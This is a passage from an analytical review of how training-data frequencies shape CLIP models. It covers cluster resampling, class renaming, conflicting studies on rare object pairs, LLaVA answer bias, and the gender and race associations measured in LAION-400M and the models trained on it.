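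DynamiCS, a method that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2026, repeats images more cautiously. It first groups the training images into 50,000 clusters by appearance and merges clusters that are very similar. It then gives cluster *i*, with *cᵢ* images, the following number of places in each round of training:

*Sᵢ* = *T* · *cᵢ*^α / Σⱼ *cⱼ*^α.

*T* is the total number of images per round, which Liang and colleagues set to half the dataset. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary random sampling, and α = 0 gives every cluster the same number of places. They chose α = 0.2, so a cluster of 1 million images gets only about four times as many places as a cluster of 1,000, because 1,000^0.2 is about 4. Small clusters fill their places by repeating images, and every round draws a new selection.

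The table compares four ways of choosing half the images from a filtered part of DataComp. All four models had the same design and were trained on the same number of images.

| Selection of training images | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
|---|---|---|
| One random half for all rounds | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| A new random half in each round | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| Resized clusters, one selection for all rounds | 68.0% | 43.7% |
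| Resized clusters, a new selection in each round (DynamiCS) | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Comparing the second and fourth rows isolates the effect of resizing, since both models could draw on the whole pool in every round. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points on ImageNet and by 10.3 on the rare concepts in Let It Wag!, which supports the claim that training more often on rare kinds of image improves accuracy on those concepts without any new photos. On LAION-400M, DynamiCS gained 5.2 and 10.2 points over random sampling on the same two benchmarks.

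Liang and colleagues also sorted the ImageNet classes by their frequency in LAION-400M captions and plotted average accuracy in 25 bins of 40 classes each. DynamiCS was more accurate than random sampling in every bin. It was also more accurate on the rare classes than a model trained on twice as many images, and only slightly less accurate on the most common ones.

The clusters don't correspond exactly to concepts, though, and accuracy falls for some rare names. In the DataComp experiment, accuracy on bird species rose from 50.7% with random sampling to 65.2% with DynamiCS, but accuracy on car models fell from 83.7% to 74.7%. This is probably because car photos look alike and form large clusters, which DynamiCS shrinks even though each car model is rare.

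Resizing clusters could strengthen or weaken shortcuts. One cluster in the study includes tennis, courts, players and balls, so showing it more often reinforces all those associations. But if polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass fell into separate clusters of 9,000 and 1,000 images, resizing would reduce the ratio between them from 9:1 to about 1.6:1. Liang and colleagues did not count the backgrounds in their clusters, so their results can't show whether DynamiCS weakens such shortcuts.

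### Changing only the class name

REAL-Prompt, a method by Parashar and colleagues, changes the class names in CLIP's prompts but not the model or the test images. It starts with the synonyms that the team had collected to count concepts. It then uses CLIP's text encoder to remove synonyms that are too close to another class, such as "big cat" for "tiger", which could also suggest "tabby cat". The most frequent remaining name replaces the original, so "cash machine" becomes "ATM".

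Changing the class names raised the average accuracy of a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M from 62.6% to 66.0% across eight datasets. Gains ranged from 0.1 points on food to 8.6 on flowers, and ImageNet gained 0.7. The image vectors stayed the same, so all of the improvement came from the text side. In the cases that improved, the model could already tell the objects apart, but the original names did not let it classify them as accurately.

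The experiment supports the claim that the choice of name affects accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the name's frequency is the reason, because a common synonym may also be clearer. For example, an image generator drew an apple with thorns when given "thorn apple", the name of a flower, but drew the right plant when given the more frequent name "datura". To isolate the effect of frequency, an experiment would have to compare synonyms that are equally clear but differ in frequency.

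Renaming raised accuracy more for rare classes than for others, but almost all of the difference came from one dataset. Parashar and colleagues define the tail as the rarest 20% of classes in each dataset. Across nine datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 points on the tail and 2.1 on the other classes, according to their supplement. EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with only ten classes, gained 18.0 points on its two tail classes. Without EuroSAT, the average gains are 2.6 points on the tail and 2.5 on the other classes.

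Renaming also complicates forecasts based on caption counts. The combined count for "ATM" and "cash machine" helps estimate how many examples the image encoder had to learn from, while the count for one name helps predict how well that name will work in a prompt. A forecast that uses only the combined count could miss an error that a different name would fix.

A second method, REAL-Linear, adds a small amount of training. It uses all the synonyms for each class to find up to 500 LAION images, then trains a simple classifier on their CLIP vectors while the encoders stay frozen. Combining this classifier with the one from REAL-Prompt raised average accuracy on the eight datasets further, to 67.8%. This supports the claim that CLIP's image vectors contain useful information that classifying with class names alone doesn't use.

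REAL-Linear helped common classes more than rare ones. Across the nine datasets, accuracy on the common classes rose from 65.7% with the original names to 72.5% with REAL-Linear, while accuracy on the rare classes rose from 52.5% to 56.0%. On aircraft, the common classes gained 15.5 points and the rare ones 1.6. A training set can only be balanced if enough images exist for each class, and Parashar and colleagues could find at most one image each for two of EuroSAT's classes, "annual crop" and "herbaceous vegetation".

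### Changing pairs while keeping single counts fixed

No published study appears to have retrained CLIP with different pair counts while keeping each concept's own count the same. That experiment would show most directly whether pair counts cause shortcuts. The table shows a possible design, in which each version of the training data contains 1,000 polar bears, 1,000 brown bears, 1,000 snowy photos and 1,000 grassy ones.

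| Version | Polar bears on snow and on grass | Brown bears on snow and on grass | What snow adds to the margin of "polar bear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pairing | 900 and 100 | 100 and 900 | ln 9 = 2.2 |
| Moderate pairing | 700 and 300 | 300 and 700 | ln(7/3) = 0.8 |
| No pairing | 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 | 0 |

If CLIP's scores follow the likelihood ratio, the gap between its accuracy on polar bears in snow and on grass should be largest in the first version and almost disappear in the third. If only the individual counts matter, the three models should perform alike. The captions would also have to mention the backgrounds equally often in all three versions, because caption detail has its own effect.

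Existing studies come close to this. Wang and colleagues created new pairings with coloured backgrounds, and later work did so with pasted objects, but both fine-tuned models that had already been trained on web data. Wiedemer and colleagues selected test images with combinations of objects that were missing from the training data. Qu and Xie used PMI to separate the frequency of a pair from that of its members. These last two studies did not change the pretraining data, so other differences between common and rare pairs could still affect their results.

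## Two studies of object pairs that reach different conclusions

Two studies from 2025 tested whether CLIP does worse on images with unusual combinations of objects. Qu and Xie found that a model trained on LAION-400M is less likely to name an object correctly when the picture also contains something that rarely appears in captions with it. Wiedemer and colleagues found that CLIP models match photos to captions almost as well when the combination of objects never occurs in their training data as when it does. The first result suggests that counts of object pairs can help predict shortcuts, while the second suggests that counts of single objects are mostly enough.

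### GenPairs: generated scenes with two objects

Qu and Xie's main test set, GenPairs, contains 200,000 generated images, one for each pair of words. One word names an ImageNet class, which is the correct answer. The other names an "accessory", something that is not an ImageNet class. Qu and Xie took the accessories from LAION-400M captions, keeping only nouns and adjectives that the language model Llama 3.1 classified as easy to picture, such as "fertilizer" but not "success". They sampled pairs across the whole range of PMI, including pairs that never share a caption. For each pair, Llama wrote a one-sentence description focused on both things, and the image generator Flux.1-dev generated the image from it.

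A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M had to name the ImageNet object in each image. It was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of images with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. Qu and Xie also describe this gap as a 30% relative difference, which implies accuracies of about 47% and 33%. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. When Qu and Xie averaged PMI over all word pairs in the description, the correlation rose to 0.99 and the gap to 18 points, so the rest of the scene seems to matter too.

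They print eight examples, four with low PMI and four with high PMI. CLIP misclassified the four with low PMI, labeling a rifle with a muffin on it as a Dutch oven, a nautilus shell on a corral fence as a night snake, a microphone in a carpenter's hand as a marimba, and a speaker dripping with butter as a joystick. It correctly classified the four with high PMI, which show a pot pie on a chart, a banana on pancakes, a speaker wrapped in cable, and a beach with a nightclub. The phrases "pie chart", "speaker cable" and "beach club" probably account for much of the PMI in three of these pairs. A pie chart contains no pie, so CLIP is unlikely to have learned from those captions that pies appear with charts.

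### A correlation between averages

The correlation of 0.97 can't apply to single images. CLIP is either right or wrong about each image, and a 14-point difference in accuracy between the extremes of PMI leaves most of that variation unexplained. If PMI is roughly normally distributed, this difference corresponds to 3.4 points of accuracy per standard deviation of PMI. Right-or-wrong results that average 40% have a standard deviation of 49 points, so the correlation across single images would be about 3.4/49, or 0.07.

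Qu and Xie must therefore have grouped the images into bins and averaged within each bin first, although they don't say how many bins. As with class frequency, averaging makes a weak link look strong. With 50 bins of 4,000 images each, a correlation of 0.07 across images becomes one of about 0.97 across bins.

The gap better indicates how much a tester would gain. CLIP gets about 60 of every 100 GenPairs images wrong, and choosing the images with the lowest PMI would raise this to about 67. GenPairs also has only one image per pair, so it can't show which pairs CLIP consistently gets wrong.

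Some of the gap could come from the classes rather than the pairs. PMI corrects for how common each word is, but only common words can have a very low PMI, because two rare words that never share a caption score close to zero after smoothing. Very high values are possible only for rarer words, because if one word in a pair appears in 2 million of 400 million captions, the pair's PMI can't exceed ln 200, or about 5.3.

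Rare classes are more likely to appear at the high end of the PMI range, so if they are harder, the gap should be smaller. But Qu and Xie counted classes by the last word of the name, so a night snake has the PMI of "snake", a common word. Groups of similar, difficult classes like the snakes could therefore be overrepresented at the low end. Comparing high-PMI and low-PMI images of the same class would remove the effect of class difficulty, but the published gap was calculated across all classes.

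### Could the image generator draw rare pairs worse?

An image generator trained on web images may have trouble with the same pairs as CLIP. If Flux.1-dev left out the rifle when asked for a rifle and a muffin, CLIP's failure to recognize a rifle would be wrongly counted as an error. Qu and Xie found the images realistic even at low PMI, but they acknowledge that generators may do badly on uncommon prompts, and they don't report how often the named object is missing.

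Flux.1-dev leaves out some of what prompts request. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports that it succeeds on 99% of one-object prompts and 81% of two-object prompts on GenEval, a test that checks generated images for the requested content. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 81% for two objects, 63% for three and 18% for six. Many of Llama's descriptions contain more than two things. The one with the microphone also includes a carpenter, a stage and the sound of a hammer.

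Omissions that are equally common at every level of PMI would lower accuracy everywhere without creating a gap. Several studies suggest that they are not equally common:

- Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, asked Stable Diffusion 3 for "flower-patterned" animals. The results got worse as the animals became rarer in LAION-400M. This varied the frequency of the animal, however, rather than PMI.
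- Ruan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost*, had GPT-4o grade Flux.1-dev on unusual prompts. Average scores for three kinds of prompt with several objects were 44, 45 and 60 out of 100. Prompts with one unusual object scored no better, at 46 to 59, so the second object was not the main difficulty.
- Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, collected 173 pairs that the generator SDXL failed to draw correctly in any of 20 attempts. Asked for "a tea cup of iced coke", it draws a glass. They blame the company that iced coke keeps in the training data, but they did not count it.

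*RADIANCE* (2026) gives the same explanation as Zhao and colleagues, that generation drifts towards frequent combinations even when the model can draw each part on its own.

But rarity alone doesn't always cause a failure. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Diffusion Models*, found that generators prompted for a mouse chasing a cat tend to draw a cat chasing a mouse, yet can draw a mouse chasing a boy. Both requests are rare, but only the first describes a common scene with the roles swapped. A muffin on a rifle has no obvious common version that a generator would draw instead, so generators may correctly draw many of the strangest pairs in GenPairs.

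Omissions could explain part of the gap. If Flux.1-dev left out the ImageNet object in 2% of the images with the highest PMI and 12% of those with the lowest, and CLIP were otherwise equally good at both ends, accuracy would fall from 47% to 42%, about a third of the gap. To explain all of it, the share of images that show the object would have to be 30% smaller at the low end, which seems too much for omissions alone.

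The generator could also include the object but make it harder to see. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), moving a dog from the centre of a picture to the edge removed "dog" from the main concepts in CLIP's image vector. GenPairs doesn't control the size or position of objects. Among the printed examples, the description of the speaker and cable specifies a close-up of the speaker, while the microphone is a small item in a busy scene. If Llama tends to write close-ups for familiar pairs and elaborate scenes for strange ones, CLIP would do worse at low PMI even if it had learned nothing about pairs.

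Qu and Xie tested four models trained on LAION-400M, and the gap shrank only from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. With 10,000 images at each end, the standard error of a single gap is about 0.7 points, so even that decrease is uncertain. They conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. They may be right, but the gap would also persist across model sizes if objects were missing from the images, since no model could recognise them.

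Regenerating GenPairs with a better image generator would be a useful check and would take little compute. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* reports that one such generator, Ovis-U1, succeeds on 98% of two-object prompts. At the 4.7 seconds per image that Qu and Xie needed, 200,000 images would take about 11 days on one graphics processor. If the gap shrank, the original images would have caused part of it.

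### ImageNet-Paste: a second object in a real photo

Qu and Xie's other test set, ImageNet-Paste, avoids most of these problems. They pasted a generated accessory, scaled to at most 10% of the photo's size, at a random position in real ImageNet photos. Flux.1-dev only had to draw the accessory on a white background, and another program then removed the background. For every class, they sampled accessories with a range of PMI values, so differences in difficulty between classes should matter less.

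The gap was 10 points and the correlation was 0.75. The lower correlation doesn't show that the link is weaker here, because correlation also depends on how many images each bin contains. By the same calculation as before, bins of about 550 images would be enough to produce a correlation this low. The gaps are easier to compare, and 10 points is not much less than 14. This result is the study's best evidence that pairs matter, because the object CLIP has to name comes from a real photo regardless of what was pasted beside it.

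The likelihood-ratio theory predicts such a gap, because a pasted object acts like a background and raises the scores of the classes it usually accompanies. Pasting a computer mouse onto a photo of a monitor raises the score of the correct class, while pasting a saddle onto the same photo raises the score of "horse cart" or a similar class. The gap therefore combines the help from objects that usually appear with the pictured class and the harm from objects that don't.

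Still, the accessories at the two ends of the PMI range may differ in other ways. Since very low PMI requires common words, the low end probably contains more everyday objects. CLIP may recognise these more easily, in which case they would lower its accuracy more, whatever the class. Comparing the same accessory on photos of classes with which it has high and low PMI would control for this.

Qu and Xie also tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet's training photos with accessories pasted in at random. The gap on new pasted images fell from 10 points to 1, but on GenPairs this training made hardly any difference compared with fine-tuning on unedited photos. They suggest that the two test sets measure different aspects of the model. Perhaps the model learned to ignore small cut-outs with sharp edges, which GenPairs doesn't contain. Part of the GenPairs gap may also come from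 the images themselves, and fine-tuning can't remove that part.

### LLaVA and the answer "yes"

Qu and Xie tested LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of questions about real photos to see whether systems built on CLIP have the same weakness. VQAv2 covers objects, numbers and positions, and TextVQA requires reading text in the picture. For each question, they averaged PMI over all word pairs in the question and its correct answer. For "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman", the words are "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

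| Questions | LLaVA with LAION-400M CLIP: correlation and gap | LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP: correlation and gap |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 0.70, 15 points | 0.76, 10 points |
| VQAv2, open-ended | 0.62, 15 points | 0.73, 13 points |
| VQAv2, yes or no | 0.80, 4 points | – |

Qu and Xie attribute these gaps to the image encoder, but LLaVA also contains a language model trained on text in which the same words occur together. If a question asks for the colour of a banana, the language model can guess "yellow" without the picture, and "banana" and "yellow" probably have a high PMI. Such guessing would also explain why replacing the encoder with OpenAI's left the pattern almost unchanged, and why a larger CLIP model reduced the gaps by less than 2 points. Asking the same questions with a blank image would show how much of the gap comes from guessing.

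The result closest to a false alarm concerns yes-or-no questions. LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in the question had a high PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. Qu and Xie conclude that it tends to answer "yes" for familiar pairs whatever the picture shows. This tendency would make false alarms more common, such as answering "yes" when asked whether there is a mouse beside a keyboard that stands alone. But their plot doesn't show that it did, because it includes only questions whose correct answer is "yes".

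More direct evidence comes from studies of systems that describe pictures. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found higher co-occurrence scores for descriptions that name absent objects than for descriptions that don't. This result needs caution because the score, as defined, is a sum over the absent objects in a description. An accurate description would therefore score zero automatically unless the researchers scored it in some other way.

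### Retrieval with combinations that never occur in training

Wiedemer and colleagues used real photos and their captions from two standard collections, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. CLIP had to find the caption for a photo and the photo for a caption, and success again meant that the right item was among its ten best matches. The researchers tested 11 models trained on five corpora, which ranged from CC-3M to LAION-400M and included the generated corpus SynthCI-30M.

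For each model, they listed the objects in every test example and searched the model's training corpus for examples containing all of them. A combination is new if each object occurs somewhere in the corpus but no single example contains them all. The number of new combinations therefore varies with the corpus and generally falls as the corpus grows.

To predict success, they gave each test example an average frequency, the geometric mean of the counts of its *n* objects:

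*f*(*x*) = ( *f*(*o*₁) · *f*(*o*₂) · … · *f*(*oₙ*) )^(1/*n*).

One rare object greatly lowers the geometric mean. Counts of 1,000,000 and 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000, while their ordinary average is about 500,000. Wiedemer and colleagues chose the geometric mean by imagining a simple search engine that first finds the photos with one object and then looks among them for the other. Its chance of success is the product of the chances for the two objects, so a low chance for either one limits the result.

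The analogy fits less well when the number of objects varies. If CLIP handles each object correctly 90% of the time, the product of these accuracies is 81% for two objects and 59% for five. The geometric mean of the objects' frequencies would be the same in both cases if all the objects were equally frequent.

After removing outliers, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the probability of success from the average frequency. Success rose with frequency for every model, and about as clearly for new combinations as for known ones. Recall on new combinations was close to recall on known ones when CLIP searched for photos. The difference was slightly larger when it searched for captions, but recall was still high. The pattern was similar when only the best match or the five best matches counted.

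Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns about each object separately and can recombine what it has learned. All the fits are statistically significant (*p* < 0.01), but with thousands of test examples even a weak relationship can reach that level, so the fits don't show that frequency can predict which individual examples will fail.

### A new set can consist of familiar pairs

The two studies define an unfamiliar combination differently. Wiedemer and colleagues write that the model must have seen each object only without the others, but their formula sets a weaker condition, that no training example contains all the objects at once. The two conditions are equivalent for two objects, but with three or more, a combination can count as new under the formula even if every pair in it is common in the training data.

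The table shows how quickly this happens in a hypothetical corpus of 400 million examples, where each object appears in 1 out of 1,000 examples, independently of the other objects.

| Objects in the set | Pairs in the set | Expected examples with the whole set | Chance that no example has the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 400 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0004 | almost 100% |

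Most sets of three objects never appear together in this corpus, although each pair within them appears about 400 times. A photo of a dog, a bench and a kite might be new to CLIP in the same way. Real objects don't occur independently, so the numbers would differ, but larger sets will always be new more often. Captions that leave out objects probably make more sets look new when they aren't.

A model with strong pair shortcuts could do well on many of these new combinations, because their pairs are familiar. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine pairs within larger sets, and they leave open how to include them.

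### Other differences between the studies

| | Qu and Xie | Wiedemer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name one object from a list of classes | Match a photo with its caption |
| Images | Generated scenes, and photos with a pasted object | Unedited photos |
| Measure | PMI of two words in captions | Whether the whole set of objects ever occurs together |
| Objects considered | Two | All that the method detects, often more than two |
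| Comparison | Highest 5% with lowest 5% | No joint example with at least one |

The way the examples are compared could by itself hide much of the effect. Qu and Xie report the gap between the two extremes of PMI. If accuracy in GenPairs rises steadily with PMI, as their plot suggests, the upper half of the images averages only about 5 points higher than the lower half. Wiedemer and colleagues also split their examples in two, but by a criterion only loosely related to the PMI of the pairs, which might reduce the difference to 2 or 3 points. They could fairly describe that as performance that "does not differ greatly".

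Their photos also probably span a much narrower range of PMI than GenPairs. They describe the combinations in these photos as plausible by definition, since someone photographed them, so a combination like a muffin on a rifle is unlikely to appear.

Retrieval may also make CLIP less prone to error because the caption usually names several of the objects. When CLIP has to classify a picture of a rifle with a muffin, the phrase "a photo of a rifle" names only one of the two objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) found that the more objects an image contains, the further its vector lies from the label of any one of them. With more than six to eight objects, the image is no closer to those labels than random noise is. A caption such as "a muffin on a rifle" matches both objects, so the muffin helps CLIP find the picture.

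An unusual combination can make retrieval easier. Suppose two objects each appear in 100 of COCO-5K's 5,000 photos. If they are independent, about two photos show both, and a model that recognises the objects will rank the right one in its top ten. If they occur together 30 times as often, 60 photos show both, and the model has to use finer details to choose among them. Having fewer similar photos to choose from could offset some of the harm that unfamiliar pairings do to recognition.

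The two conclusions are also closer than they sound. Even in GenPairs, CLIP names the object correctly in about a third of the images with the lowest PMI, choosing from a long list of classes. The odds of a correct answer are 1.8 times as high for the images with the highest PMI, while the strength of the association differs by a factor of about a hundred between the printed examples of low and high PMI. An ideal model that followed the likelihood ratio could depend far more on the accessory, although the exact amount would also depend on how strongly the accessory is associated with the rival classes. CLIP seems to recognise objects largely on their own, with some influence from the objects that appear with them.

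Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reach a similar middle position in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They tested whether models can handle new combinations of familiar concepts, and found that CLIP did better than chance but was far from perfect. In their own training experiments, a greater variety of combinations helped, but more data alone did not.

The most important difference seems to be that the new sets contain familiar pairs, which means Wiedemer and colleagues hardly tested Qu and Xie's claim. The use of retrieval is the next most important. Flaws in the generated images probably enlarge the gap in GenPairs, but they can't easily explain the 10-point gap in ImageNet-Paste.

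### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same CLIP model both tasks on the same unedited photos, each with exactly two prominent objects. Researchers would calculate each pair's PMI from the images in that model's training corpus, and compare pairs whose objects are equally frequent and equally large in the photos. People would check that both objects are visible.

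| Where performance is worse at low PMI | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In classification and in retrieval | Pairs matter, and counting only whole sets hid the effect |
| In classification only | Captions that name both objects protect retrieval |
| In neither | Generated or edited images produced most of Qu and Xie's gap |

Photos of rare object pairs exist, though perhaps not of the strangest pairs. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) selected COCO photos containing pairs of objects that occur together fewer than 200 times, and these photos made up 23.6% of the test set. For two captioning models, the share of captions naming an absent object was about 2 percentage points higher on these photos. An experiment to measure a 5-point gap in CLIP's accuracy would need about 2,500 photos in each group, which would give the gap a standard error of 1.4 points.

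Such a test would show whether pair counts predict errors, which is what a forecaster needs, but showing that they cause the errors requires retraining. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) did this for classes and styles, training CLIP models on data that left out chosen combinations, such as sketches of certain classes. In some cases, models trained on sketches of only some classes were worse at recognizing sketches of the other classes than models trained on no sketches at all. A shortcut could explain this, because a style that appears with only some classes in training becomes evidence for those classes.

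Photos of both objects can reveal only misses, so a test for false alarms would also need photos of one object from each pair without the other. If CLIP uses one object as a cue for the other, it should name the absent object most often for the pairs with the highest PMI, which are the same pairs on which it makes the fewest misses.

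## Gender associations in LAION-400M and in the models trained on it

Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each gender appears in LAION-400M images whose captions contain a given word, and compared the result with CLIP's scores for more than 2,000 words. The likelihood-ratio account requires counts of how often something visible in the image accompanies a word in the caption, which neither study of object pairs made.

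For most of these words, gender fits the definition of a shortcut. Being a woman isn't part of being a nurse, but most LAION-400M photos with "nurse" in the caption show women. A CLIP model that relies on gender could fail to recognize a male nurse, or label a photo of a female doctor "nurse".

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues ran the object detector YOLO11 over their copy of the corpus to find people. They discarded bounding boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. One person checked the detector on 200 images and found no mistakes in 82.5%. In 10% the detector had boxed something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

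To label gender, the researchers used three visual question-answering models to classify 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, and trained a SigLIP classifier on them. They then used the classifier to label the whole corpus. On held-out boxes, the classifier gave the agreed label 97.2% of the time. The labels record how people look, which may differ from how they identify, and they leave out non-binary people.

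The team used seven groups for race and ethnicity. They searched the captions for country names and related terms, and kept a training image only if all three models chose the group the caption suggested. The resulting classifier reached 87% accuracy on held-out images, but it labelled more than half of the boxes in LAION-400M "unclear".

Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. They and the classifier never disagreed on whether someone was a man or a woman, only on whether the picture was clear enough to tell or showed both. Agreement on race was lower, with a Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.64 between the people and the classifier and 0.65 between the two people.

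The labelling models are similar to the models under test. SigLIP resembles CLIP, and one of the three models that labelled SigLIP's training images was LLaVA, which is based on CLIP. When a person was mostly hidden, the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing. If it labelled half-hidden people in nurses' uniforms as women, the count for "nurse" would include too many women. CLIP might make the same mistake, in which case the count would match CLIP's associations partly because of the shared error. The hand-labelled sample makes frequent errors of this kind unlikely, but it is too small to check individual occupations. The risk is greater for race, because a classifier trained on photos with "Iraq" in their captions may have learned to recognise uniforms or headscarves.

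### Who appears with which words

Men account for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. Only 17% of the images show both, so a caption usually accompanies an image of just one gender.

The team searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. They adapted the list from So-B-IT, a collection of potentially prejudicial words that Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues compiled to test CLIP in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024). Men appeared with the crime words 57% more often than their share of the corpus would suggest. Men make up about 55% of the people labelled as either a man or a woman, so an increase of this size would raise their share to over 80%. People labelled Middle Eastern appeared with the crime words 206% more often than expected, or about three times as often, and people labelled Black 51% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared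 22% less often than expected.

A caption counted in these figures may not describe the person in the photo as a criminal. A photo with "arrest" in its caption may show a police officer, and "battery", which is also on the list, can refer to the electrical kind. CLIP's training doesn't distinguish between these uses, though. A model trained on the larger LAION-2B shows a matching association. Hamidieh and colleagues compared its scores for faces from different groups and found that "terrorist" was the crime word it associated most strongly with Middle Eastern faces. The word's average similarity to those faces was about one standard deviation higher than to other faces.

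The tone of the captions also differs by gender, but the direction depends on the measure. A word-based sentiment score classed 33% of captions for images of men as negative, compared with 21% for images of women. A hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions for images of women, and many of the highest scores were for sexually explicit material.

### Predicting CLIP's associations word by word

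To test whether such counts predict a model's associations, Girrbach and colleagues needed a much longer list of words. They took most of it from 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", which Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues had used to study online image searches. Removing words that were missing from the WordNet dictionary or appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M left 2,261 categories. They tested 356 So-B-IT words separately.

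To measure each word's gender association in the corpus, the researchers found all captions that contained the word, kept those whose images showed only women or only men, and calculated the share of these images that showed women.

For the model, they compared the word's text vector with the vectors of many images of women (*F*) and men (*M*):

*d*(*c*) = [ mean cos(*x*, *c*) over *F* − mean cos(*y*, *c*) over *M* ] / standard deviation of cos(*w*, *c*) over *F* and *M* together.

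A value of 1 means that images of women are, on average, one standard deviation closer to the word than images of men. If the two groups are the same size and the similarities are normally distributed, a random image of a woman is closer to the word than a random image of a man about 79% of the time.

They then fitted a straight line that predicts *d* from the share of women. *R*² is the proportion of the variation in *d* between words that the line accounts for. They repeated the test with photos from LAION-400M itself, photos of people from the Phase dataset, and computer-generated faces from CausalFaces. They also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B. For each word, they collected up to 100 generated pictures that each showed one person, and measured the model's gender association as the share that showed women.

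| Model and images | Correlation | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, photos from LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, Phase and CausalFaces | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The CLIP figures are for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and the pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. The highest correlation comes from photos that were in the training corpus. Those photos also show clothes and surroundings that differ between men and women, so *d* measures more than gender for them. The other two image sets better indicate how well the counts would predict associations on new pictures.

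These correlations are across individual words, so averaging within bins hasn't inflated them as it did the correlations for class frequency. If both measures were normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 to 0.84 would mean that in 77% to 82% of random pairs of words, the word with the larger share of women in the corpus also has the higher *d*. Of the 10% of words with the largest share of women, 51% to 61% would be among the 10% that the model associates most strongly with women. The equivalent overlap for class frequency and accuracy was only 22%, at a correlation of 0.3.

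More accurate counts might predict the models' gender associations even better. Fewer than a third of LAION-400M images contain a labelled person, so a word that appears in 100 captions might have only 25 usable images, and the estimated share of women among them would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

### Why a straight line works almost as well as a curve

Curved fits raised *R*² by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The likelihood-ratio account predicts a curve, but one that is nearly straight for most words. If images of women and men differed only in gender, the expected difference in score for a word would be

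ln [ *q*/(1 − *q*) ] − ln [ *b*/(1 − *b*) ],

where *q* is the share of women among the word's images and *b* is their share in the corpus. For nine evenly spaced values of *q* from 10% to 90%, this quantity has a correlation of 0.994 with *q* itself. Only near the ends does it bend sharply. Going from 90% to 99% adds as much as going from 50% to 92%. Girrbach and colleagues found such a bend at one end, where CLIP's association was disproportionately strong for words that appear almost exclusively with men.

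They also found that words appearing equally often with women and men in the corpus tended to lean male in CLIP. The formula predicts a neutral or slightly female association for these words, because women make up slightly less than half of the people in the corpus.

### Where the counts predict less

The fit was weaker for the So-B-IT words. Many are adjectives that often describe something other than a person, such as "rich" or "content".

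The correlations were weaker again, low but still positive, when Girrbach and colleagues tested 59 crime words and 42 personality traits separately. They attribute this to the small samples, but a small sample makes a correlation uncertain without systematically lowering it. A more likely reason is that the words within each group have similar gender associations. Every crime word except "felony", for example, leaned male in both the corpus and the model. If the share of women varies only a third as much within a group as across the full list, a correlation of 0.80 falls to about 0.4 with the same underlying relationship.

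The team also used a different corpus measure in this test, the share of women's captions that contain a word minus the share of men's captions that do. This measure gives common words larger values. With equally many captions for each gender, a word in 25,000 women's captions and 30,000 men's would seem more male than a word in 100 women's captions and 300 men's, although the second is far more skewed. The weak result may therefore be due as much to the measure as to CLIP.

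The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who aren't white. White people account for about 28% of the boxes, and Black people, the next largest group, for about 7%. For a word with 100 captions, that would mean roughly two images of a Black person.

Combinations of gender and race are even rarer, but models still learn associations with them. Hamidieh and colleagues used the model trained on LAION-2B to find the 100 faces closest to "a photo of a homemaker". More than half showed Indian women, who make up about 7% of the balanced face collection used for the search. A forecast based on gender alone could predict that "homemaker" is associated with women but would miss the stronger association with Indian women.

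### Captions that mention gender

Before the person labels existed, Hamidieh and colleagues estimated gender from the captions alone, by counting LAION-400M captions that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 72.1% of these captions for "maid", 69.0% for "nurse", 32.6% for "farmer" and 25.8% for "CEO".

Counts based on captions tend to understate how one-sided an occupation is, because people are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found words indicating gender in the captions of 68% of photos of female mechanics but only 30% of photos of male ones. If 10 of 100 photos of mechanics show women, the captions would mention gender for about 7 women and 27 men, so a caption-only count would put the share of women at about 20%. Of the other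 66 photos, about 3 would show women, or 5%.

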